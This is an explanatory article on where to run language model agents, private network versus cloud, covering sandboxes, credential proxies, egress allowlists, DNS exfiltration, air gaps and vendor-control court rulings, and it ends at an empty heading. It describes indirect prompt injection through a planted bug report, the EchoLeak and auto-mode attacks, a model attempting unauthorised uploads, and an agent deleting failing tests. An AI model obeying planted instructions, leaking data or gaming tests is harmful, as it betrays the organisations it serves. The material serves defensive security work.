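# Running language model agents on a private network: security gains and trade-offs against cloud hosting

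## The parts of an agent and where each can run

A language model agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can run a command, use the result to choose its next step and carry on for hours, often with nobody watching. Organisations that use agents give them access to source code, internal databases and passwords, so they have to decide whether to run them on machines they control, at a provider such as Google or Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), or partly in each place.

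An agent consists of several programs and several stores of data, and an organisation can place each one separately. People tend to describe the choice as "local or cloud", which is therefore too coarse for security purposes.

The example used throughout is an invented software company that keeps its code in a private repository. Whenever a developer submits a change, a build server compiles the program and runs the tests. When a build fails, an agent starts automatically, looks for the cause, edits the code and submits a repair. To understand what went wrong, it reads bug reports written by customers and other outsiders. To submit the repair, it uses a token, a string of characters that works like a password and lets whoever holds it read and change the repository. Nobody approves the individual steps. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists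 "fixing broken builds" first among the work that agents now do unattended on customers' code.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a build fails. The harness, which is the program that drives the model, assembles a text containing the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the log of the failed build and a bug report that looks related. It sends this text to the model, which returns more text. If the reply calls for an action, it includes a tool's name and an input for that tool, in a format the harness can parse. Here, the tool might be the shell and the input a command that reruns the failing test.

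The harness finds the request in the model's reply and passes it to the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent's commands and code run. The sandbox executes the command and returns the output. The harness adds the request and the output to its record of the session, then sends the updated conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model's reply contains no request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, writes the sandbox step as `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a name and an input and returns a string. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports the crash to the model as a failed tool call, and the model's next reply can request another try.

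The model does only a small part of this work. In a worked example from Caktus Group's *LLM Basics* (2025), developers offer a model a Python function named `cactify_name`. The model replies with no text, only a request containing the function's name and the argument "Colin". The developers then run the function in their own program, because "the model only constructs the call". Their example uses Ollama, a program that runs downloadable models on the user's own computer. Spring AI's *Function Calling*, a manual page for Java programmers, likewise explains that Ollama's interface never calls the function itself, so the programmer's code has to call it and return the result.

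A model only emits text. It cannot open a file, send an email or contact its maker. The harness or a tool makes every network request, including the one that carries the conversation to the model when the model runs elsewhere. When a hosted service offers web search, software around the model does the searching. However, *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025), an article by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, warns that some downloadable model files contain malware that runs when a program loads them. Malware aside, moving a model onto a private network changes who can read the conversation, while the harness and tools still determine what the agent can reach.

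### Six parts with a location

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines an LLM system as the set of software components that put a model to use. It argues that a security assessment must cover weaknesses in those components as well as in the model. An agent has six parts whose location can be chosen: the model, the harness, the sandbox, the credentials, the session history and the tool servers.

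The model needs more computing power than any other part of the agent. Customers cannot download Claude, so a company that wants to use it must send requests to Anthropic or to a cloud company that offers it, such as Amazon. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. According to Palo Alto Networks, the larger ones need a farm of graphics processors, while smaller ones fit on a developer's workstation. The harness is ordinary software that needs little computing power, so it can run almost anywhere that has a connection to the model.

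The agent runs its commands in the sandbox, which may be a container or a virtual machine. These differ in how well they isolate what runs inside them. For the build-repair agent, the sandbox holds a copy of the repository, the compilers and the packages the build needs.

Credentials include the repository token, the key for the model provider and any passwords for other services. A company can keep them in the sandbox, in the harness's configuration or in a separate vault. With a vault, a proxy program adds the credential to the agent's request and forwards it, so the secret never enters the sandbox. Anthropic first kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, which meant that an attacker who could influence Claude could obtain the tokens just by getting it to read its own environment. Anthropic later adopted the vault and proxy for many of its tools.

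The session history is the log of prompts, replies, tool calls and results. It can be as sensitive as the repository because it contains the text of every source file the agent opened, and it remains after the run ends. Anthropic's design keeps the log outside both the harness and the sandbox so that a new harness can resume where a crashed one stopped.

Tool servers let the agent get data or take actions that the sandbox can't provide, such as searching the bug tracker or querying a customer database. Many are MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to agents. A tool server doesn't have to run in the same place as the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, an agent whose commands run in Anthropic's cloud can query a private MCP server behind the customer's firewall, and an agent whose commands run on the customer's machines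 can use a public one.

Until recently, these parts were harder to run separately. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as common for a harness to run in the same container as the files it works on. Anthropic's own service began with the harness, sandbox and session in one container. Customers who wanted Claude to work on resources in their private networks had to either join their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. After Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, it could let customers choose where to run each part.

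### Four arrangements

Each of the six parts can run in either of two places, which allows sixty-four combinations, but the available products mostly use four. In the table, "inside" means on a network that the organisation controls. That network may be in its own building or in a cloud account that it rents and administers, so a private agent can run on Amazon's hardware. Tool servers can be inside or outside in every arrangement except the last.

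| Arrangement | Inside the organisation | At a provider | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the provider | Nothing, apart from any private tool servers | Model, harness, sandbox, credentials, session history | Claude Managed Agents in its standard form; Google Cloud's Managed Agents API |
| Only the sandbox inside | Sandbox and the files in it | Model, harness, session history, most credentials | Claude Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes |
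| Everything but the model inside | Harness, sandbox, credentials, usually session history | Model | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents; Claude Code in a self-hosted environment; OpenClaw with a hosted model |
| Everything inside | All six parts | Nothing | OpenClaw with a model that Ollama or vLLM serves |

A cloud-hosted agent has all its parts at the provider, and a private deployment has them all inside the private network. The two middle rows show split deployments, which divide the agent in quite different places.

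During 2026, Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for long-running agents, offered setups matching three of the four rows. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes the standard form, in which the customer defines an agent and sends it tasks, and Anthropic supplies the loop, the sandbox and the storage. Google sells a similar service. By default, the sandbox described in Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* can query only public internet locations, so a build-repair agent there would need extra configuration to reach a company's internal package store.

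In May, Anthropic began letting customers supply the sandbox. The customer runs a small program, called a worker, that takes tasks from a queue at Anthropic, executes each tool call locally and sends back the result. Credentials are more complicated in this arrangement than the table shows. Anthropic's service can normally fetch a GitHub repository for the agent, but it rejects the request when the customer supplies the sandbox. The company in the example would have to supply the checkout itself, and would probably keep the repository token on its own machines while Anthropic's vault held the tokens for MCP servers. OpenAI had added local execution to its agent-building toolkit in April, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, though without this division between a loop run by the provider and tools run by the customer.

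The rest of the service followed on 12 November, as a private beta. According to KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German trade report, the customer now runs a server, a PostgreSQL database for the history, and the workers. The model still runs outside the customer's network, as Pogorelec (2026) states in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, objects to the phrase "inside your security perimeter" in Anthropic's headline because every model call leaves that perimeter. Before this product existed, any company that wrote its own harness and called a hosted model from it already had everything but the model inside its network.

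Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* introduces a version of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that fits the same row except for the transcript. The Claude Code process, the files and the secrets stay on the customer's machines, but Anthropic stores the transcript so that a developer can resume the session from another device.

A "local" setup may run the agent, the model or both on the user's machine. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat applications such as WhatsApp or Slack. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the sessions, memory files, configuration and workspace stay on the user's machine, while prompts go to whichever model provider the user has chosen. Someone who connects OpenClaw to Claude therefore runs the agent locally but not the model. Ollama runs the model on the user's machine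 and supplies no sandbox or vault. Installing Ollama alone provides a local model but no agent.

NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* shows how to connect OpenClaw to Ollama, or to vLLM, another program that serves models, so that prompts are sent only to a port on the same computer. Data can still leave the private network in other ways. If a user reaches the assistant through Telegram, every message passes through Telegram's servers. OpenClaw's *Local models* also includes a configuration, "Local-first with hosted safety net", in which a hosted model takes over when the local one fails, which turns a private deployment into a split one.

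### Reachable, connected, exposed

Whether any of these arrangements is secure depends on the company's threat model, which states which attackers it assumes, what they can do and what it wants to protect. For the build-repair agent, one threat model has a stranger scanning the internet for open machines, another has a stranger who can only file a bug report, and a third has a dishonest employee at the model provider. Moving the model onto the private network stops the dishonest employee but not the stranger who files the bug report. The attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can send something to the system or take something from it. For this agent, it includes the bug tracker and the package registry as well as the network ports.

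Inbound traffic travels over connections that machines outside the network open to machines inside. Outbound traffic, or egress, travels over connections that machines inside open. Data flows both ways once either kind of connection is open. The worker in a self-hosted sandbox needs only outbound access to the web, but it receives commands through the connection it opens, so a firewall that refuses all inbound connections would still let those commands through.

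Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker is the user and types the instructions in, from an indirect form, in which the attacker hides them in a document or web page and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The indirect form is more relevant here. For example, somebody could file a bug report that contains, below a plausible description of a crash, a paragraph telling the agent to copy the repository to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the result is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. The paper cites EchoLeak, a mid-2025 case in which emails with planted instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

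With these terms it is possible to separate three properties that people run together when they call an agent private.

An agent has no public address if nobody on the internet can open a connection to it. This is fairly easy to arrange. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces MCP tunnels, which give a hosted agent access to private tool servers with "no public endpoints". The tunnels use a single outbound connection, so a server behind one has no public address but is still connected to the outside.

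An agent has no outbound path if nothing in it can open a connection to the outside. OpenClaw's standard container for sandboxed commands has no network access, but the Gateway next to it still connects to chat services and model providers, and sandboxing is off by default. An agent with no outbound path is much harder to use. For example, a build that downloads packages will fail unless the company keeps its own copies. The usual compromise is an allowlist, which blocks all destinations except those listed. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic suggests a list for an agent that fixes builds, which might contain only the server that hosts the code and the package registry.

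The remaining property, no outside content, means that the model's input contains nothing an outsider wrote. The build-repair agent cannot have this property, because its job includes reading outsiders' bug reports. Network design does not provide it either, because an employee could carry the reports into a sealed room on a disk, and an instruction hidden in them would work just as well there. The agent could not send the code to a stranger from that room, but it could still put a flaw into the program it was repairing.

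There are three views on where an agent like this should run. The first is that the company should keep all six parts on a private network, so that its code and token never have to pass through anyone else's machines. The second is that it should leave the whole agent to a cloud provider, because the provider's specialists can secure, update and monitor the system better than most companies could. The third is that it should rent the model but keep the sandbox, and perhaps the harness and credentials, on its own network, so that it can use a provider's best models without giving the provider direct access to its systems.

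## The case for keeping the whole agent on a private network

A company that hosts all six parts of an agent can check what happens to its code. A cloud provider may promise to delete prompts, isolate customers from one another and leave a model unchanged, but the customer can verify very little of this from outside. On a private network, the company's own staff can read the firewall rules, inspect the disks and compare the model file with the one they approved. Unlike any split deployment, a fully private agent can also work with no outbound path, because its model runs inside the network.

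Suppliers of private systems state the case most bluntly. In *Why Aflac, KPMG, and Dayforce Are Running AI Agents*, Smith (2026) interviews Anurag Gurtu, chief executive of Airrived, a startup that sells racks of graphics processors with models and agent software already installed. "Nothing leaves," Gurtu says of the rack. He says customers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific want one because they do not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with sensitive data, cannot predict their bills for hosted models, and lack people who can build agent systems. His client list includes the insurer Aflac, the accounting firm KPMG, several banks and some government agencies, but a seller's list is weak evidence of why those organisations bought the product.

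Defence users worry more about control. At a meeting in February 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) likewise objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Advocates of private deployment share this complaint, though neither Hegseth nor Thayer argues for open-weight models on private servers, and the department had used Claude through contractors' platforms.

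The most detailed accounts of how to build such a system come from people who run agents on their own hardware. Brandon Lee writes about home networks, and Mark Bartlett writes the guides at InsiderLLM, a site about local models. Both want to isolate the agent partly because they don't fully trust the model.

### Building the network

The invented software company would start by downloading an open-weight model and loading it on an internal server with a program such as vLLM. No provider would then receive the prompts, but InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, published in November 2026, warns that the feeling of privacy is justified for the model's weights but not for the agent's tools.

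Bartlett's guide describes several recent cases. On 26 October, Cohere, which sells its own models, published a trace of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, attempting a security exercise to write a rule for detecting suspicious downloads. The agent listed a directory, looked for file-transfer programs, read the machine's name-lookup settings and tried to upload a test string to a storage address in Alibaba's cloud. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route out.

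Outside the laboratory, the developer of a plug-in that blocks such addresses recorded 367 attempts to reach invented Alibaba URLs. In another project, a page-rendering tool fetched eleven such URLs, and one request contained part of the file the agent was working on. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The network can block this traffic whatever the cause, and the remaining steps explain how.

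The company puts the agent's machines on their own VLAN, a virtual network that shares cables and switches with the rest of the office but can exchange traffic with it only through a router or firewall. In *I Gave an AI Agent Its Own VLAN in My Home Lab*, Lee (2026) does this for Hermes, an open-source agent, and makes access one-way, so Lee can reach the agent's machine but it can't reach Lee's. A firewall can enforce this by tracking which side opened each connection, allowing replies but blocking new connections from the agent's side. Lee then opens access to individual resources as the agent needs them. At the company, this separation stops a hijacked build-repair agent from probing the payroll database or a developer's laptop. Lee's agent still has internet access and can take instructions over Telegram, so the VLAN protects the rest of the network without making the agent private.

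The company's firewall refuses every connection from the segment to the internet unless a rule permits it. On a single Linux machine, an administrator can get the same effect with a network namespace, which gives a program its own set of network interfaces and starts with no route to anywhere. The harness can still exchange data with a model on the same machine through a local socket, which works like a file that two programs read and write. Blocking outbound traffic by default is what stopped the upload in Cohere's sandbox, and it works even for addresses that nobody thought to put on a blocklist.

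If parts of the system still need outside sites, they send their requests through an allowlist proxy, which forwards only requests to listed hosts. The firewall has to block every other way out, because any program can ignore its proxy setting. The proxy can't stop someone from leaking data through a listed host, such as a code-sharing site where anybody can open an account.

**Controlled name lookups.** An attacker can use DNS lookups to extract data without a direct connection. Before a program connects to a site, it asks a DNS resolver to translate the site's name into a numeric address. A resolver that doesn't have the address asks a server run by the name's owner. Suppose a command in the sandbox looks up `k7f3q9.attacker.example`, where the first part encodes a piece of a password. The company's resolver sends the name to the attacker's server, and the attacker decodes the piece. To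 prevent this, the company gives the segment a resolver that answers for internal names and refuses all others. The allowlist proxy looks up outside names itself, after checking them.

**An internal package mirror** holds the company's own copies of the packages that builds need, and staff decide which packages and versions go onto it. It keeps the sandbox away from the public registry and blocks packages that a model has invented. InsiderLLM cites a test of 16 code models in which commercial models invented, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. The test dates from 2024 and current models may do better, but an attacker can exploit a single invented name by publishing malware under it. The protection depends on staff approval, because many mirrors fetch and keep any package a client requests, which would include the attacker's.

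The company runs its own version of Anthropic's vault and credential proxy, which also checks that each request concerns the right repository before adding the token. Someone who takes over the sandbox can't copy the token and use it elsewhere, but can keep sending requests through the proxy while they control it.

Developers who work from home must join the company network through a VPN, an encrypted connection with its own login, before they can open the agent's control page. Strangers who scan the internet can find the VPN server but none of the systems behind it. The company has to patch that server promptly because it is the only part of the network exposed to the internet.

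The firewall, resolver, proxies and harness send copies of their logs to a separate central server that the agent can't log in to. These copies let staff notice, for example, that an agent has requested an unlisted host forty times in an hour, and they preserve the evidence if a command in the sandbox deletes the local logs. They don't block anything, and like the session history, they need the same protection as the repository.

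For the build-repair agent, the firewall would then permit roughly the following connections and no others.

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model server | Prompts and replies |
| Harness | Sandbox | Tool calls and their output |
| Harness | Bug tracker | Reading reports |
| Sandbox | Package mirror | Packages for the build |
| Sandbox | Credential proxy | Reading and changing the repository |
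| Credential proxy | Code server | The same requests, with the token added |
| Package mirror | Allowlist proxy | Fetching packages that staff have approved |
| Staff on the VPN | Harness | Starting and inspecting runs |
| All machines | Internal resolver and log server | Name lookups and copies of logs |

The sandbox has no connection to the internet in this design, even through the allowlist proxy. Only the mirror uses that proxy.

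### The air gap

An air gap goes further by removing every cable and radio link between the agent's network and any other, so the package mirror can't fetch anything and staff can't connect from home. With no connection to other networks, an administrator's mistake in a firewall rule can't let traffic in or out.

People have to carry updates into the private network. Someone downloads a package or security patch on a connected machine, checks the publisher's digital signature, scans the file for malware and copies it to a removable drive. A colleague inside repeats the checks on a machine reserved for imports and adds the file to the mirror. People can bring in model weights the same way. At four bits each, the 125 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would take up a little over 60 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Instead of removable drives, some organisations use a data diode,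 a link whose hardware can send data in only one direction.

This procedure delays every patch and gives attackers a way in through the drive. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, could spread on USB drives. Builds would still start the build-repair agent at once, because the build server is also inside the network, but bug reports from customers would arrive in batches whenever someone carried them over. An air gap suits a defence contractor or a bank's most sensitive system better than a company that changes its product every day in response to users.

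### Testing whether the block works

A network that looks closed may be open. Bartlett tried several ways of blocking a stand-in agent's network access on machines running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. One used systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. A service run under an ordinary user's account can include settings meant to cut off its network access, but when Bartlett ran the stand-in this way, all its traffic got through. An administrator who read the configuration file without testing a connection would have thought the agent was isolated.

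Another of Bartlett's set-ups failed in the opposite way, by blocking traffic it should have allowed. A firewall rule accepted traffic from every user except the agent, and the firewall refused everything else. This included the last packets of other users' connections, probably because Linux sends those packets after a program has closed its connection, when they no longer have an owner for the rule to match. Nothing leaked, but a fault like this can tempt an administrator to loosen the rules until users stop complaining.

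Watching the agent for a while is a poor test. Cohere saw the upload behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, so someone who watched 10,000 calls would have more than a 90% chance of never seeing it. The rate also varies with circumstances. When Cohere gave the model the beginning of a download command and added the option that saves the result to a file, the share of completions naming a host on its watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

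Deliberately trying to connect to the outside is a better test. The tester runs commands under the agent's own account, started the same way as the agent, and tries to reach a server that the company has set up outside for the test. The attempts should include a connection by name, a connection by IP address over both IPv4 and IPv6, a name lookup in a domain the company owns, and a request that ignores the proxy settings. The tester then reads the outside server's logs, because an error message inside the sandbox shows only that no reply came back, and the request may still have left.

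To interpret the result, the company should check that the same commands succeed from an unrestricted machine, since a failure could otherwise mean that the outside server is down. It should also check that permitted connections still work from the sandbox. The test has to cover every tool, because the eleven invented URLs mentioned earlier went out through a page renderer, which a test of the shell alone could have missed. Updates and restarts can change firewall rules, so the company should repeat the whole test after each one.

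### What the company gains against each threat

If the network works as designed, a stranger who scans the company's addresses finds no agent to attack and no login page where they can try stolen passwords. A hosted service has to accept logins from the internet, so a stolen password or key may work from anywhere unless the customer restricts it. On the private network, the thief would also need to get through the VPN. This benefit disappears if someone exposes the control page to the internet by mistake, as many owners of private systems have done.

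A breach at a provider can expose the session histories of many customers at once, which also makes the provider an attractive target. A company that runs the whole agent on its own network keeps no session history with a provider, but it has to defend its own servers. The main dispute between this position and the case for the cloud is whether the company defends them as well as a provider would.

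A provider keeps prompts for as long as its terms and the law allow, and the customer has to trust the provider to delete them. Even the version of Claude Code that runs on a customer's own machines leaves a transcript with Anthropic. With a private deployment, the company decides how long to keep prompts and can check its disks to confirm they were deleted, but it also has to account for copies in backups and central logs.

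Customers of a hosted service usually share its machines, storage and software, so a fault in how the provider separates them could expose one customer's data to another. A private system avoids this risk because it has no other customers, but an agent that serves several departments, such as personnel and engineering, can still leak data between them unless each has separate sessions and credentials.

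### A vendor that changes or withdraws the model

A provider can also retire a model or replace it with one that behaves differently. The build-repair agent might pass months of tests with one version and then start deleting failing tests with the next. A downloaded model file stays the same until its owner replaces it. In 2026, two US courts considered how much a vendor's influence over its model matters for security and ruled in opposite directions.

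The case began when the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the technical argument in a memorandum, writing that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

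Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence about how the department runs Claude. Once Anthropic has given the model to the department or a contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The deployed model doesn't change by itself, and an update means training a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

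On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law in this case, passed in 2018, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. It is broader than the law before Lin, which concerned an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks this reading treats open contract terms as if they were sabotage. Judge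 Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deceptive acts.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Lin's order describes one such incident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

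The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

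Both rulings partly support the case for private deployment. Lin's findings suggest that an organisation with its own copy of a model has little reason to fear that the vendor will alter it during a task. This holds even for a closed model like Claude if the vendor has no access to it. The appeals court was concerned with the next version, and open weights solve only part of that problem. Whoever trains the successor to Qwen3.8 will decide how it behaves, and a company that rejects it will have an ageing model. The company could at least retrain the old model itself and keep it running without anyone's cooperation, though some open-weight licences also restrict use.

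On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and they lost access to Claude within days, although Anthropic hadn't withdrawn it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Hosting Claude on the agencies' own servers wouldn't have helped, because the order banned its use. An agency whose harness worked with several models would have recovered faster, and any of the four arrangements would have allowed such a harness.

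### The work of running it

The most obvious objection is that a company has to build, patch and monitor every barrier described above. It also has to pay for the hardware, and most companies can run only lower-quality models themselves. Gurtu, who favours private systems, concedes some of this. He tells Smith that a company assembling its own system has to install a model such as Llama or Mistral, plus separate programs for running the agents, complex reasoning and automation. He also says that people with these skills are scarce.

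His answer is to sell the rack finished, and he compares buying one to buying a laptop instead of installing Linux. Delivery takes about a month to six weeks, and the customer can air-gap the rack. Buying it finished removes much of the assembly work but makes the buyer depend on Airrived for updates. The buyer should ask how those updates arrive, because a permanent maintenance connection would reopen the outbound path that the rack was supposed to close.

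Apart from the model server, the setup uses ordinary parts of a corporate network, and a software company probably already has a code server, a VPN and a firewall. Bartlett, who has nothing to sell, built and tested the outbound block alone on personal machines, but two attempts failed without warning, and only the tests revealed it. A company that can assign someone to run such tests after every update has a reasonable answer to the objection. A company with a few developers and no network administrator could easily end up believing its agent is sealed off without having checked.

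## The case for leaving the agent to a cloud provider

A company without a network administrator can avoid most of that work by renting the whole agent. The provider runs all six parts and fixes flaws in them. Supporters argue that this arrangement keeps the agent away from the company's own files, that a provider patches its systems faster than a customer would, and that its specialists watch for abuse. They add that the strongest models are available only this way and that small users pay less.

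### Someone else's computer

Coding agents normally ask for approval before almost every command, but the build-repair agent does not. In *Designing agentic loops*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) names three dangers of letting an agent work unattended. The agent may delete something important, and an attacker may use it to steal code or passwords, or use its machine to attack somebody else. The user can put the agent in a secure sandbox, run it on "someone else's computer" or take the risk, as Willison thinks most people do.

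Willison prefers to run agents on someone else's computer, usually through GitHub Codespaces, which rents out containers on Microsoft's servers. If an agent goes wrong there, it wastes Microsoft's processing time. At worst, an attacker steals the code in the container or pushes bad code to the attached repository.

Willison can accept that outcome because his best-known project, Datasette, is open source and anyone can already read its code. The software company in the example would lose much more, since its private code and the program its customers install are the main things it needs to protect from this agent. Running the agent in the cloud keeps it away from the payroll database and the developers' laptops, but it doesn't protect the code or the program, because the repository token works from anywhere.

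The case for cloud hosting is most convincing when the alternative is running an agent on a laptop. Alpert (2025) points out that desktop operating systems have no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank account and the file of cloud credentials. Separate user accounts would help, but people do all their work under one. In 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, a blogger describes turning off Claude Code's approval prompts because they were tedious. The blogger considers local coding agents "inherently unsafe" and now worries that Claude Code will one day erase the whole computer.

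A private network protects the laptops as well as the cloud does if the agent has its own segment. Even Willison considers running an agent in a container on one's own machine a reasonable risk for most people. The cloud's advantage here is convenience, which matters a lot if the company would otherwise never build the segment.

### Patching and monitoring

A cloud provider can update its harness and sandbox once for all its customers, while a company that runs the agent on a private network has to update every component itself.

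Slow updates have become more dangerous. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether an attacker could exploit that interval in Firefox. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked backwards from the published fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. An attacker could presumably do the same with vLLM or OpenClaw, whose fixes are also public, and would have weeks to attack a company that installs updates once a month.

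Providers use open-source components too, so they face the same race to patch them, though they have staff dedicated to it. Their patches cover only their own systems, and the customer still chooses the compilers and packages for its builds. Pluto Security (2026), a company whose researchers examined Claude Managed Agents from the inside in April, notes that any custom tool a customer adds runs in the customer's own application. Neither the provider's sandbox nor its vault protects that application if the agent sends it a malicious input.

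The case for specialist monitoring is plausible but harder to check. A provider sees the traffic of many customers, so an attack on one can alert it to attacks on others. Palo Alto Networks argues that hosted models are also easier for the customer's own security team to track, because the provider's administrative tools list which models are running and who may use them. A developer can install a downloaded model on a virtual machine without telling anyone. Its example is a model that sorts customer support tickets and handles personal information that nobody has accounted for. Palo Alto Networks sells software that finds such models, but a company can easily test the claim by searching its own machines.

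Some public evidence shows how well providers' automatic checks work. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that approves commands without asking the user. It scans tool output for planted instructions, and a second model reviews each proposed action. According to Pluto Security, these checks miss 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data. Its researchers saw no sign of a similar check in Claude Managed Agents, though Anthropic may run one without documenting it.

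In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that he said succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode 80% of the time. As Willison describes it, Claude Code unpacks an archive and runs a harmless-looking program, which loads a malicious file from the archive because the file has the same name as a standard Python module. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends containers, restricted egress and monitoring for unattended agents, whoever owns the machine.

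### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that rejects hosted models gives up the best ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

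On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so an organisation that refuses to run Chinese models is about six months behind instead of three. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

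The gap briefly looked even smaller in October, when Moonshot first offered the model. It scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which each scored 53. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier.

Other measurements show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026. An older comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. This is probably because developers train on public questions, deliberately or not. If the index Raschka used has the same weakness, the real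 gap is wider than three months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is also wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI (October 2026), found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from half a year earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found closed models ahead in every comparison since 2023. For the build-repair agent, this probably matters most when a repair touches code that handles passwords or input from strangers.

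Whether three months matters depends on the work. Companies were already using closed models to repair builds in September 2026, and a model that matched them in December would still be useful. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, while closed laboratories may pull ahead where they can train on feedback from their users. Repairing builds is closer to repetitive work.

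Size is a bigger obstacle for a small company. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, 24 times as much as those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in the Cohere trace. A company that can afford only the smaller model is further behind than Raschka's 93 days. It could also rent Kimi from Moonshot or another host, and would then be using an open-weight model through a cloud provider.

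### Resistance to planted instructions

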